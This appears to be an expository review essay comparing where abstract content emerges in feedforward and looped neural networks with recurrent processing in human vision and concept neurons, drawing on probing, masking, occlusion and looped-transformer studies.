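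They also followed individual prompts through the layers. For "the capital of France is", they compared the signs at the last token with those of every word in the vocabulary. At 12% of the depth, the nearest words included "capital", "city" and "currency". At 38% they included London, Madrid and Paris, and Paris dominated only at about 75%. Attention may have copied "capital" from earlier in the prompt, which would explain the result at 12%. London and Madrid do not occur in the prompt, so by 38% the network seems to have narrowed the answer to a type of city. This is abstract content that appears before the answer, but it appears in the middle third of the layers.

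A useful baseline for such studies is the same readout applied to the lookup vectors, using both the single token's vector and the sum of the vectors across the whole text. Only the improvement over this baseline can be attributed to computation in the layers.

### When every layer scores 100%

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains an extreme case of the word confound. The study tested Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, on two kinds of written problem. In one, the model had to decide whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the starting point, and in the other it had to evaluate logical expressions. A linear probe on all 4,096 entries of the activation distinguished the two kinds with 100% accuracy in each of the model's 32 layers.

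The navigation problems contain words such as "left" and "forward", while the logic problems contain "True" and "and", so the probe could tell them apart without any information about space, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The result therefore doesn't show where the network represents space.

An intervention gave a much more localised result. The researchers computed the difference between the average lookup vectors of text tokens and image tokens, then removed this direction from one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points, from 42.0%, but raised accuracy on logic by 5.6 points. Navigation accuracy fell by about 21 points at layers 6 and 7 and by at most 6 points in the first five layers. Removing the direction at layer 20 did not reduce it. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a comparable model trained only on text, had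 almost no effect.

The experiment shows that Chameleon's performance on navigation problems depends on this direction at layer 5, an early layer, but it does not establish whether the direction represents space or something else. The problems are yes-or-no questions, so a model that lost all information about position and guessed should still be right about half the time. Chameleon was below that level before the intervention and fell to about 14% after it, so the removal probably also affected whether the model gave a usable answer.

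To remove the difference in vocabulary between the tasks, Zhang and colleagues fitted further probes on navigation problems alone. They calculated the true end point of each route and tested whether a probe could classify it as ahead of the start or behind it. At layer 5 of Chameleon, the probe was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer. Accuracy was lower for classifying whether the end point was far from the start (66%, compared with 50% for guessing).

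Even this may be word-level content, because a probe could often guess "ahead" or "behind" by comparing how many steps the text describes as forward and backward, without following the turns. In eight of the ten models tested, the best layer for this question was the one the researchers label the embedding layer. The last token's lookup vector could not contain the route, so the label probably refers to the output of the first layer, where attention may already have collected such counts. In these eight models, distance from the start was easiest to read in late layers, as one would expect if word counts are available early and the full route takes longer to work out.

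Probes can also miss a direction that the model uses. In another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, a random direction at layer 8 of 36 separated navigation from logic with 82.5% accuracy on average, while the corresponding direction between text and images reached only 54%. Yet removing the text-image direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on questions about arrangements of coloured objects by 76 percentage points and barely changed accuracy on a logic task.

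### Early routes in an image model

In pictures without text, colours and shapes can play the same role that word identity plays in text. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how CLIP recognises abstract concepts in icons. For example, an icon for "angry" might show a frowning face with flames. They replaced the perceptrons in the model's 12 layers with transcoders, networks that imitate a perceptron using a small number of active features at a time. They could then estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the final score for "angry".

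To find the most important routes, they gave the final score one unit of credit and traced it backward. They divided each feature's credit among the earlier features that had raised its activity, in proportion to their contributions. The credit peaked in layers 0–1 and 4–5 and fell sharply after layer 6.

Most of the credit in these layers went to perceptual features such as colours and simple shapes, so this is not strong evidence for early abstract content. The share going to features for objects, abstract ideas and written text grew gradually with depth. The early routes matter because the later concepts depend on them, as recognising a written word depends on seeing its letters.

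The counting method also favours early layers. If every feature drew equally on the original input and all earlier layers, half of the credit would pass through the first layer, a third through the second and only one thirteenth through the twelfth, because credit from later layers is passed back to earlier ones. This makes the first peak less surprising, but it cannot explain the second.

Ding and colleagues also measured how closely the features along each route matched the target concept in meaning. On some routes the match improved steadily towards the output. On others it stayed flat, peaked early, or was high at both ends and low in between. The early peaks are the closest thing in the study to early abstract content, but they depend on the labelling method, which gave each feature the labels of concepts that tended to be present when it was active. If flames in the icons are usually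 orange, a feature in layer 1 that detects only orange could receive the label "fire", which is close in meaning to "angry".

To check that the routes matter, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features that carried the most credit. At one of the stronger noise levels, disrupting the features that carried half of the credit lowered the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold, while disrupting random features had a far smaller effect. This confirms that CLIP relies on these features, but it doesn't show that the early ones are labelled correctly, because damaging a colour detector would also harm a concept that only forms several layers later. Icons with blue flames and orange water would test the early labels better, because a feature for fire should respond to the flames and a feature for orange should respond to the water.

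## Recurrent processing in the human brain

Unlike CLIP, the human visual system is recurrent. When someone looks at a cup, signals travel from the eyes to early visual cortex at the back of the brain, then through a series of areas to the lateral occipital cortex and the temporal lobe, where neurons respond to whole objects. Researchers call this first pass the feedforward sweep. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025), at least one lateral or feedback connection runs alongside every feedforward connection in this pathway. Lateral connections link neurons within an area, and feedback connections run from later areas to earlier ones. In this literature, "recurrence" usually refers to both kinds of connection.

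### The first 150 milliseconds

Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, measured how quickly information about an object appears in the brain. They showed 15 people pictures of objects for 34 ms each and used magnetoencephalography (MEG) to record the magnetic fields of their brain activity from outside the head. For every millisecond, they trained a classifier to distinguish two pictures using the pattern across the sensors and tested it on recordings it had not seen. Accuracy rose above chance 79 ms after a fully visible object appeared and peaked at 139 ms. Electrodes inside the brain have detected information about an object's category in higher visual areas after only about 100 ms. This leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth, so researchers usually treat processing in the first 150 ms as mostly feedforward.

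The boundary is only approximate. Signals reach early visual cortex well before they reach the temporal lobe, so lateral connections can be active in one area before another has received any input.

These classifiers work much like linear probes, which Yang and colleagues also used on recordings from macaques. Linear readouts therefore work on recurrent systems as well as feedforward networks, so we cannot tell from their success which kind of system produced the signals. Each MEG sensor also sums the activity of many neurons, so individual neurons may not read the information the way the classifier does.

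### What a mask interrupts

Researchers usually separate recurrence from the feedforward sweep with backward masking. They show a picture very briefly, then a high-contrast pattern called a mask. By the time the mask's signals reach a brain area, the first signals from the picture have already moved on. Feedback about the picture then returns while the area is processing the mask, which disrupts the interaction between the feedback and the area. If the mask doesn't affect the feedforward sweep, any difference between responses to masked and unmasked pictures must come from recurrence.

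An example with round numbers shows the weakness of this argument. Suppose the mask appears 50 ms after the picture, and signals take 70 ms to reach a certain area. The picture's signals arrive at 70 ms and the mask's at 120 ms. Feedback about the picture that returns at 130 ms will meet the mask's signals, as intended. But without the mask, neurons in the area might also have kept responding to the picture's feedforward signals after 120 ms, and the mask cuts this response short too. Masking does shorten the firing of neurons in IT, a late visual area in monkeys, as we would expect under either explanation. Many studies support the recurrence interpretation, but a mask probably disturbs more than feedback.

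Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, used masks to study where and when recurrence matters. They showed people pictures of 24 everyday objects on natural backgrounds. A mask appeared either 17 ms or 600 ms after the picture disappeared, so the two conditions differed only in the mask's timing. They paired masks and pictures at random, so a classifier could not identify the object from the mask. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 31 people (EEG) to measure timing, and scanned the brains of 27 people with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow, to measure location.

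People could still do the task with the early mask. In the EEG sessions, they chose the correct answer from two options about 79% of the time, compared with 88% with the late mask. Classifiers could also identify the object in both conditions from about 70 ms, but between 110 and 560 ms they did better with the late mask.

Xie and colleagues then fitted classifiers in one condition and tested them in the other, as is done to find abstract content in a network. From 120 ms, accuracy was clearly lower across conditions than within them, and the gap was largest at about 200 ms. In the scans, transfer between conditions was only slightly better than chance in the lateral occipital cortex and no better than chance in early visual cortex. A weaker signal probably doesn't fully explain these results, because classifiers fitted and tested with the early mask still worked well. Representations were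 also more stable with the late mask, meaning that a classifier fitted at one moment worked at a wider range of other moments.

### From simpler features to more complex ones

To find out what kind of information had changed, Xie and colleagues compared the brain with AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network that classifies photographs. Its early layers respond to simple features such as edges, and its later layers to more complex ones. The researchers measured how differently the brain responded to the two pictures in each of the 276 possible pairs of the 24 pictures. They did the same for each layer of AlexNet and calculated the rank correlation between the brain's differences and the layer's. A high correlation means that pictures that produce similar responses in the brain area also tend to produce similar responses in the layer.

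| | Early visual cortex | Lateral occipital cortex |
|---|---|---|
| When the early mask had most effect | About 100 ms | About 175 and 300 ms |
| Best-matching layer, early mask | 2 | 4 |
| Best-matching layer, late mask | 2 | 8 |

In the lateral occipital cortex, the best match moved from the middle of AlexNet to its last layer when recurrence had time to act. This shift was moderate (Hedges' g = 0.56, p = 0.039). The location of the peak with the early mask is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from layer 4 to layer 8, so the change in features is less certain than the finding that masking affects both areas. A second network, ResNet-50, showed the same main pattern.

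Recurrence might add complex features that the feedforward sweep did not compute, or it might amplify features already there, for instance through attention. Xie and colleagues could not distinguish these possibilities. Their scans covered only the visual pathway, so they also could not trace where any feedback came from. The brain seems to rely on loops to add or amplify these features, but the result does not show that such features require loops, since AlexNet computes the features of its last layer in a single pass.

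### Objects behind other objects

If one pass is enough for easy pictures, recurrence should matter more for hard ones. Much of the evidence comes from studies of occlusion, where one object partly hides another. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which neural responses that distinguish between objects came 50 to 100 ms later when the object was partly hidden.

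The MEG study by Rajaei and colleagues found delays of about this size. When 60% of an object was hidden, decoding first rose above chance at 123 ms instead of 79 ms and peaked at 199 ms instead of 139 ms. When 80% was hidden, decoding failed, although people could still name the category more often than chance. Failing to decode information from outside the head therefore does not mean that the brain lacks it.

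A weak signal can look like a late one because it takes longer to rise above the noise. To test for this, the researchers trained classifiers at each moment on fully visible objects and tested them at every moment on hidden ones, then did the reverse. If the signal were only weak, classifiers trained on visible objects should work better than those trained on hidden ones. The researchers found no such asymmetry. The classifiers worked at pairs of moments that were shifted in time, which fits a real delay.

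Masking also had a larger effect when objects were partly hidden. For fully visible objects, a mask had no significant effect on decoding or on people's accuracy. When objects were 60% hidden, the mask made people less accurate, and decoding no longer rose significantly above chance. The difference between masked and unmasked trials was clearest from 185 to 237 ms, around the time of the delayed peak.

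This seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues, who found effects of masking on objects in plain view. However, their objects had natural backgrounds, and separating an object from its background may need recurrence. They also tested about twice as many people and could detect a change in the code even where overall accuracy changed little. The study that found no significant effect had 15 participants, so it is weak evidence that there is none.

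Kang and colleagues take the delays and masking effects as strong evidence for processing that extends over time, but not as proof of recurrence.

### Explaining away the occluder

Kang and colleagues propose a specific job for the additional processing. Suppose a brain or a network has to decide whether a partly hidden item is a bag or a pullover, and considers both equally likely at first. It sees no handle. If 90% of bags show a handle when nothing covers them, and pullovers never have one, then

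> P(bag | no handle visible) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 9%

Now suppose it recognises that a boot is lying across the place where a handle would be. The boot would hide any handle, so the absence of a visible one is no longer evidence against a bag, and the probability returns to 50%. The boot has "explained away" the missing handle. It can then use the rest of the visible shape to judge whether the object is a bag.

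To see whether networks learn to do this, Kang and colleagues trained 23 convolutional architectures on pictures of two overlapping items of clothing, in which the front item hid 50% to 75% of the one behind it. Some of the recurrent networks named the front item at one time step and the hidden item at the next. They were usually better at naming the hidden item than similar networks trained to name only that one. Feedforward networks, which named both items at once, were slightly worse at naming the hidden item when they also had to name the front one.

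Two results suggest that naming the visible item first helps because of occlusion, and not just because it is an extra task. Naming the hidden item first did not help recurrent networks name the visible one, which needs no explaining away. Networks that named the hidden item first also did worse on it than networks that named the visible item first. The advantage of naming the visible item first also appeared in CORnet-R, a recurrent model of the primate visual system, on more realistic pictures of three-dimensional objects.

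The most direct evidence comes from an intervention like those on language models. After a recurrent network had processed a picture for one step, the researchers replaced its internal state with the state from another picture with the same hidden item but a different item in front. This made the network worse at naming the hidden item but barely affected how well it named the front item. The effect was largest when they replaced the state of the lower layers. The network was evidently using information about the front item to identify the hidden one, not just storing it.

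However, a further experiment showed that explaining away does not require recurrence. Kang and colleagues built feedforward networks that identified the front object at an intermediate layer and the hidden object at a later layer. These networks did better on the hidden object than networks with the opposite order, even though both had the same number of steps before identifying it. The advantage seems to come from having information about the front object in time to help identify the hidden one. A recurrent network can use this information by running for another step, while a feedforward network needs a later layer.

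An online experiment tested for explaining away in people. Participants saw a single object, then two overlapping objects, and had to name the one at the back. They were right 76.5% of the time when the single object was the one later shown in front, compared with 72.5% when it was a random object. They also answered about 40 ms faster. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the quality checks, but the advantage appeared at low, medium and high levels of occlusion.

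Ordinary priming makes people quicker to recognise an object they have already seen, or more likely to report it. Here it would favour the object in front, which was always the wrong answer, so the advantage fits explaining away. But people who knew the front object in advance could also have found it easier to rule out when choosing an answer, without any change in how their visual areas represented the hidden object. The test measured only answers and response times, so it cannot distinguish these possibilities.

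Another network from the same study, Recon-Net, shows how a representation could change. It receives the picture and a separate image of the occluder, reconstructs the hidden item, and revises the reconstruction over five steps. A classifier trained without occluded pictures could identify the items in these reconstructions almost as accurately as one trained on occluded pictures. Sometimes the first reconstruction belonged to the wrong category and later steps corrected it. The design follows recordings from monkeys that suggest an exchange between visual area V4 and the prefrontal cortex. Because Kang and colleagues built this exchange into the network, its success shows that the mechanism can work, but does not show that the brain uses it.

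### How much depth can replace

In the comparison by Kang and colleagues, the best recurrent network ran for ten steps, and a feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers did nearly as well. Across all the architectures, accuracy tracked the number of successive nonlinear steps much more closely than the number of parameters, and it levelled off after about eight steps. For the same number of parameters, recurrent networks did far better than feedforward ones because they reuse their weights. Loops may therefore let a brain with limited space carry out many steps, even if they allow few computations that a deeper network could not perform.

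Depth also helps to separate objects from their backgrounds. *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues, 2020) tested seven ResNet networks with between 6 and 152 layers. The objects appeared on a white background, in a familiar setting or in an unsuitable one. All the networks did worse in the unsuitable setting than in the familiar one, but the gap was much smaller for the deepest network than for the shallowest. The six-layer network did better with a familiar background than with a white one, so it must have used the background as a clue.

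The researchers covered small parts of the pictures in turn and found that background pixels mattered less to deeper networks. Shallow networks also gained more than deeper ones from training on objects already cut out of their surroundings. Deeper networks had apparently learned to ignore the background without a separate mechanism for finding an object's outline.

Moving from a feedforward to a recurrent CORnet changed the results in the same way as moving from a 6-layer to an 18-layer ResNet. The two CORnets also differ in depth and number of parameters, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of recurrence. The networks did not behave exactly like people. People who saw each picture for 32 ms, followed by a mask, did best when the object had no background, whereas the networks did as well or better with a familiar background.

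If recurrence explains how people recognise difficult pictures, recurrent networks should predict human answers better than feedforward ones. Maniquet and colleagues tested this by comparing nine recurrent and six feedforward networks with 218 people on pictures from eight categories, such as cats, buses and bananas. The pictures came in 17 versions, including objects behind black blobs, with missing parts or on cluttered backgrounds. Masks lowered human accuracy on the hard versions but not significantly on the easy ones, so the test should have favoured recurrent models if they work like the brain.

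Recurrence made no significant difference once network size was taken into account. Larger networks were more accurate (accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 with the number of parameters), and the versions that were hard for them corresponded more closely to those that were hard for people. VGG16, a large feedforward network, did best on both measures.

The same items can be hard for networks and for people even when the two make different mistakes. The researchers counted how often people and networks confused each category with every other category. Among the recurrent networks, larger ones matched human confusions less well (the correlation between size and match was −0.84). Among the six feedforward networks, the match did not decline with size. Adding recurrence can therefore make a network more accurate but its errors less like those people make.

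Both kinds of network failed to reproduce some features of human vision. When many small blobs covered 80% of an object, people did much better than the networks. Maniquet and colleagues also expected lateral and feedback connections to help with different kinds of pictures, because brain studies link them to different functions, but they found no such difference. They tested only a few ways of building recurrence into a network, and trained the networks on ordinary photographs rather than the difficult versions. The results therefore count against these particular models more than against the idea that recurrence shapes human vision.

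### Neurons that respond to a concept

The studies described so far concern recognising what is in a picture. A concept such as "tie" also has a name, uses and associations. Some neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and the amygdala, respond to a concept in several forms. Researchers call them concept cells or concept neurons. In a case from 2005, a neuron in one patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name.

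Recording from single neurons requires electrodes inside the brain, so the evidence comes from people with severe epilepsy whose doctors implant electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues recorded from 2,512 neurons in 12 such patients for *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021). The patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?", then saw two pictures one after the other and chose the one that answered it.

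In each session, the researchers used four pictures, selected from about 100 because neurons responded to them. They found 128 neurons that responded to exactly one of the four. Of these, 61 also responded more strongly to questions that named the pictured concept than to other questions, and these counted as concept neurons. A concept neuron does not necessarily respond to only one concept, because a neuron that prefers a picture of a necktie among four pictures may also respond to many things the patient never saw.

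One neuron responded to a picture of a tie. When the patient had to compare the tie with a strawberry shown after it, the neuron responded again during the strawberry picture. Of the 61 concept neurons, 33 showed such late responses to pictures they did not otherwise prefer. These responses came about 400 ms later than a response to the preferred picture would have.

Bausch and colleagues used two control tasks to test whether the comparison mattered. In one, patients saw the same sequence of pictures but only counted red crosses on the screen. In the other, they compared each picture with a third object named in the question, so they had no reason to compare the pictures with each other. The late responses to the second picture disappeared in both tasks. They were also not significant when patients judged which picture was brighter, which requires comparing the pictures but not their meanings.

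When the question itself named the tie, some concept neurons responded late to both of the pictures that followed. These neurons could also become active again after falling silent. At the end of these trials, a prompt told patients which of their two comparisons to report. If that comparison involved the neuron's preferred concept, the neuron became active again about 500 ms after the prompt. Whichever comparison the prompt asked for, other neurons, which did not distinguish between the pictures, had increased their firing about 250 ms earlier.

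The same strawberry produced late responses in one task but not in another, so these responses must depend on the task and on what came before, as well as on the second picture. Bausch and colleagues suggest that the strengths of connections between neurons may store the concept during the silence, but they acknowledge that other brain areas could be keeping it active. A delay of 400 ms leaves plenty of time for feedback, but the recordings do not show its route. The patients' seizures or medication might also affect the neurons. Doctors place the electrodes where each patient needs them, so much of the brain goes unrecorded.

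### Feedback in the anterior temporal lobe

Damage to another part of the temporal lobe suggests that this part stores the meanings of concepts. In semantic dementia, the front of both temporal lobes gradually deteriorates, and patients lose all kinds of knowledge about objects. They may not know an orange's name or that it needs peeling. Many researchers therefore regard this region, the anterior temporal lobe, as a hub that combines information from the senses. A pear is shaped more like a light bulb than an orange, but the hub would group it with the orange by combining shape with taste, smell and touch.

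Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga (2026) bring together two earlier studies of this hub in *Controlled Semantic Cognition*. They co-wrote those studies, so their agreement with them is not an independent assessment. In one study, Jackson and colleagues trained recurrent networks with seven architectures to link features from three artificial senses. The architecture that best captured the full structure of the concepts had a single hub for all the senses, several layers of processing and a few direct connections between the hub and the senses. Every architecture included feedback, so this comparison does not show what a network would lose without it.

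In the other study, Tiesinga and colleagues recorded from inside the brains of epilepsy patients while they watched short videos of actors handling objects. Patients had to decide either whether the actor was a man or a woman, which requires a concept, or which of two actions the actor was performing. The researchers focused on two neighbouring regions at the front of the right temporal lobe, the tip and a region just behind and below it. To estimate the direction in which signals travelled between them, they used Granger causality. If x and y are the activity at two electrodes, the method predicts y at time t from the four previous samples of both:

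> y_t ≈ a_1·y_(t−1) + … + a_4·y_(t−4) + b_1·x_(t−1) + … + b_4·x_(t−4)

The method counts x as influencing y if x and the past of y together predict y better than the past of y alone.

In the task about men and women, the lower region began to influence the tip about 140 ms after the video appeared. A stronger influence in the opposite direction followed within about 30 ms, so the tip seems to send information back almost as soon as it receives any. But a third area could produce the same pattern by sending one signal to both places with different delays, and Tiesinga and colleagues could correct for this only for areas where they had electrodes. Their task was also purely visual, so it could not directly test whether the tip combines the senses. Scans in other studies have usually shown the strongest activity in the lower region.

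Feedback also makes it harder to locate where abstract content arises. In the model, each layer below the hub receives sensory input from only one sense, but it also represents information from the others because the hub sends it back. An electrode in such a layer would detect abstract content that originated in a later layer. This cannot happen in a feedforward network, where any abstract content at layer 5 must have arisen at or before that layer.

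### Concept neurons and CLIP

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI described neurons in CLIP's image network that resemble concept cells. One responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The version of CLIP they studied is feedforward, so a neuron can respond to both a picture of something and its written name without recurrence.

The resemblance is limited because CLIP's neurons respond to the word when it appears in a picture, so CLIP receives both words and pictures through vision. Bausch and colleagues also showed their questions on a screen, although other studies of concept cells have used spoken names as well. Sharing a code between words and pictures can also cause mistakes. When the OpenAI researchers stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

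CLIP shows nothing like the late response to the strawberry. Its response to a picture does not depend on what it processed before, because nothing carries over from one pass to the next. This difference is partly due to CLIP's input. A transformer that received the question and both pictures together could use attention to bring information about the tie into the strawberry's position in a single pass. It would also have the earlier activations available throughout, whereas the patients' neurons had to recover the concept after falling silent.

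Researchers also associate recurrence with pattern completion, in which part of an object is enough to restore the rest. Xie and colleagues suggest pattern completion and attention as possible explanations for the effect of masking at 300 ms. CLIP can recognise an object from a part of it, but its final output cannot change its earlier layers, and it cannot process a hard picture for longer. Any correction must happen in the remaining layers, as it did in the feedforward networks that identified the occluder first.

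People can also form a new association after a single event, such as meeting a friend in an unfamiliar café. Bausch and colleagues cite an earlier study in which neurons in the medial temporal lobe changed their preferences as patients learned to associate pictures. In their own task, where the relations changed from trial to trial, they saw no lasting change. However, pairs of concept neurons tended to fire in a consistent order when patients compared the two concepts. Bausch and colleagues propose that this could strengthen the connections between the neurons, though they did not measure those connections. CLIP's weights stay fixed while it processes a picture, so it could store a new association only through further training.

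## What recurrence language models have and lack

Unlike CLIP, a chatbot has a loop outside the single pass, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input. How much recurrence this provides depends on which earlier results each layer can access.

### Where information can go

In a transformer that writes text, the activation at layer l of token t depends only on the layer below, at that token and the tokens before it:

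> h_(l,t) = F_l( h_(l−1,1), h_(l−1,2), …, h_(l−1,t) )

Information can move to later layers and later tokens, but never to earlier ones. Suppose a 30-layer model computes a result at layer 20 of the fifth token. Every later token can use that result from layer 21 onwards, but not in its first 20 layers. The fifth token's activations also stay the same, even if a later word shows that the model misinterpreted that token.

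When the model generates a token, the token's vector from the lookup table becomes an input to the first layer. This is the only route from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it carries less than 15 bits per token, while the activation that produced the token contains thousands of numbers.

Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, argue that this makes it hard for transformers to keep track of a changing situation. Such tasks involve a state s that changes with each new input x:

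> s_t = f( s_(t−1), x_t )

If a transformer applies this rule one step at a time, it must compute each new state at least one layer above the last, so a 30-layer model can make at most 30 updates.

Many tasks have a shortcut that avoids recurrence. To tell whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s, a recurrent network can flip one bit of memory each time it reads a 1. A transformer can instead combine the digits in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so 1,024 digits need only 10 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for a large class of such problems. As Mozer and colleagues point out, the proof shows that a solution exists, but training may not find it. A transformer can also look up an earlier token when needed instead of tracking a state. This makes it trivial to remember one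 item across a long gap, which was hard for the recurrent networks of the 1990s.

Some failures to keep track of information have little to do with missing feedback. When Mozer and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 to think of a number and respond to guesses, it replied that the number was lower than 60, lower than 41 and higher than 70. A version that reasons in writing chose 42, then told the user that 42 was too high, even though the chosen number was in its input, where every layer could use it.

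### A meaning that arrives too late

Mozer and colleagues' main example is the word "bank". A user wrote that Fred had taken the day off, pulled out his fishing pole and driven to the bank. The user then asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, and Gemini 2.5 Flash advised against sandals for fishing at a river bank. When the user next asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, it replied that this was "highly likely".

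The proposed explanation comes from a 2025 study of Gemma 2 9B by Lepori and colleagues. In that model's shallow layers, the activation at "bank" mixed the two meanings, and the river meaning became dominant only in deeper layers. Suppose this happens at layer 6, as in Mozer and colleagues' diagram. When the model later processes "ATM", the layers up to layer 6 have access only to the ambiguous version of "bank". Money banks have ATMs, so these layers may start to favour "yes". The river meaning is available from layer 7, and the remaining layers then have to reverse that answer. Lepori and colleagues found that errors occur when the model forms its answer before the word's meaning has settled.

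The conversation about Fred is weaker evidence than the measurements on Gemma. Gemini's first answer contained the words "river bank", so the right meaning was already in the network's input by the second question. Something else must explain its mistake. For instance, it may have attended to the user's "bank" rather than its own. Mozer and colleagues add that the same model sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make this error much less often.

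If the explanation is right, the depth at which abstract content arises determines how many layers can use it at each later token. Most layers can use a meaning that forms a fifth of the way through the model, but hardly any can use one that forms near the end.

### Sending late results back

Two-step questions raise the same problem within a single answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to get from the description to "spider", then from "spider" to eight. If "spider" only appears in a late layer, the layers that could have supplied the number of legs may already have run.

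In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran and colleagues copied activations from late layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue from there. This corrected the model's answers to some two-step questions, which suggests that it had the knowledge for the second step, but in layers that ran before the result of the first step was available. The copying adds one pass of a loop, but the researchers chose what to copy and where, so the experiment does not show that a model with a built-in loop would send back the right activation.

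Written reasoning can achieve something similar without outside help. Once the model has written "The animal is a spider", every layer can read the word "spider" and work on the second step. Written reasoning is a form of recurrence in the sense that the results of deep layers affect shallow layers at the next token, for as long as the model keeps writing. Mozer and colleagues cite formal results that transformers can solve more problems with such intermediate text than without it.

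However, only the words return to the first layer. Everything else in the activation stays at the depth where the model computed it. Writing also takes time and fills up the input. Mozer and colleagues therefore call written reasoning a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. Readers of a novel, for example, don't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters are related. The objection is that written reasoning is inefficient and unlike human thought, which doesn't imply that it fails.

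### Turning a loop into layers

According to a standard argument, the difference between recurrent and feedforward networks is smaller than it seems. If a recurrent network runs for three steps, its final state is

> s_3 = f( f( f( s_0, x_1 ), x_2 ), x_3 )

Making a copy of a recurrent network for each step and connecting each copy to the next produces a feedforward network with exactly the same outputs. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this "unrolling" with a three-neuron network adapted from a 1986 work by Rumelhart and colleagues. To the extent that the brain is a recurrent network, a deep enough feedforward network could therefore reproduce whatever the brain does in a limited time.

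A recurrent network can be unrolled into an equivalent feedforward network, but only for a number of steps fixed in advance. The recurrent network can keep looping for as long as a task lasts, whereas the unrolled version stops at its last layer. If a network updates its state at every word, unrolling it takes 100 copies of the network for a 100-word paragraph and 100,000 for a 100,000-word novel.

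The copies also need identical weights, which ordinary training does not enforce. A standard transformer may have to learn the same operation separately at several depths. For example, a fact about spiders helps with the two-step question only if the model stores it in a layer after the one where "spider" appears. A loop makes the same weights available at every step. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that recurrent vision networks do better for their size.

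A recurrent network and its unrolled copy produce identical outputs, so no behavioural test can distinguish them. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, separate how well a model predicts behaviour from how well it explains what causes it. Unrolling preserves the predictions but changes the physical process that produces them.

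### What happens in each loop

A looped transformer combines the two designs by applying the same block of layers several times. This adds depth without adding weights, but does not remove the limit on tracking a state. The model still processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, so each new state must still be computed in a higher layer than the last. Looping 48 layers four times provides 192 layers for this. Mozer and colleagues explain that unlimited tracking would require the deep layers at one token to feed the shallow layers at the next. Training would then have to process the text in order, which is much slower.

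In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) asked whether each loop goes through the same stages as a whole feedforward model. Among other things, they measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, from 0 if each token attends to a single token to 1 if it attends equally to all tokens up to its own position. In feedforward models, this measure changes with depth in a characteristic way.

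| Model | What it loops | Attention pattern within a loop | Do the activations settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | All its layers | Like that of the Llama family | No |
| Retrofitted Llama | The middle layers of an existing model | Like the middle of the original model | Yes |
| Parcae | A middle block | Like that of the same design trained without repetition | Yes |
| Huginn | A middle block of four layers | Unlike any known feedforward model | Yes |

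Ouro and Parcae learned these stages from scratch rather than inheriting them from an older model. Blayney and colleagues attribute Huginn's unusual pattern to the way it rescales its activations at every layer.

The researchers ran each of four models for 128 loops and measured how far the activations at every earlier loop were from those at the last. The activations settled quickly in three models but kept drifting in Ouro. In the models that settled, each layer settled on its own activation, so the model ended up repeating a fixed cycle.

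Supplying the original input again in every loop helps a model settle. Leaving out the nonlinear part, each loop computes

> x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·e

where x is the state and e is the input. If these are single numbers with A = 0.25 and B·e = 3, a state that starts at 0 goes to 3, 3.75 and 3.94 and approaches 4. If A = 1, it goes to 3, 6 and 9 and never stops growing.

Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small versions of Parcae with different values of A and at most 16 loops. With A = 1, predictions got worse and the attention pattern drifted when the model ran more loops than in training. With A = 0.25, both stayed stable up to 128 loops. A model that has settled can therefore run extra loops without harm, but they change very little.

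A model can repeat the same stages without sharing weights between layers. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026) compared looped models with a model "grown" by duplicating its middle layers during training. The copies were free to diverge. In both kinds of model, the attention layers showed a pattern that repeated every four layers, the size of the looped or duplicated block. Both also relied more on their late layers than a standard model did.

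The same study shows how far looping can replace separate layers. The comparison uses reasoning tasks, including copying words and following chains of assignments such as a = 3, c = a, and factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

| Model | Different layers | Layers applied | Reasoning tasks (accuracy) | Factual questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 4 | 16.6% | 10.4 |
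| Looped six times | 4 | 24 | 33.8% | 15.1 |
| Standard | 12 | 12 | 35.4% | 17.3 |
| Looped twice | 12 | 24 | 41.2% | 15.3 |
| Standard | 24 | 24 | 34.6% | 18.6 |

A model with four looped layers nearly matched one with 24 separate layers on reasoning, but not on facts. This makes sense if reasoning benefits from more steps while facts need weights to store them. However, the standard 12-layer model did slightly better at reasoning than the 24-layer one, so small differences between these models may not mean much.

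### The same weights, different steps

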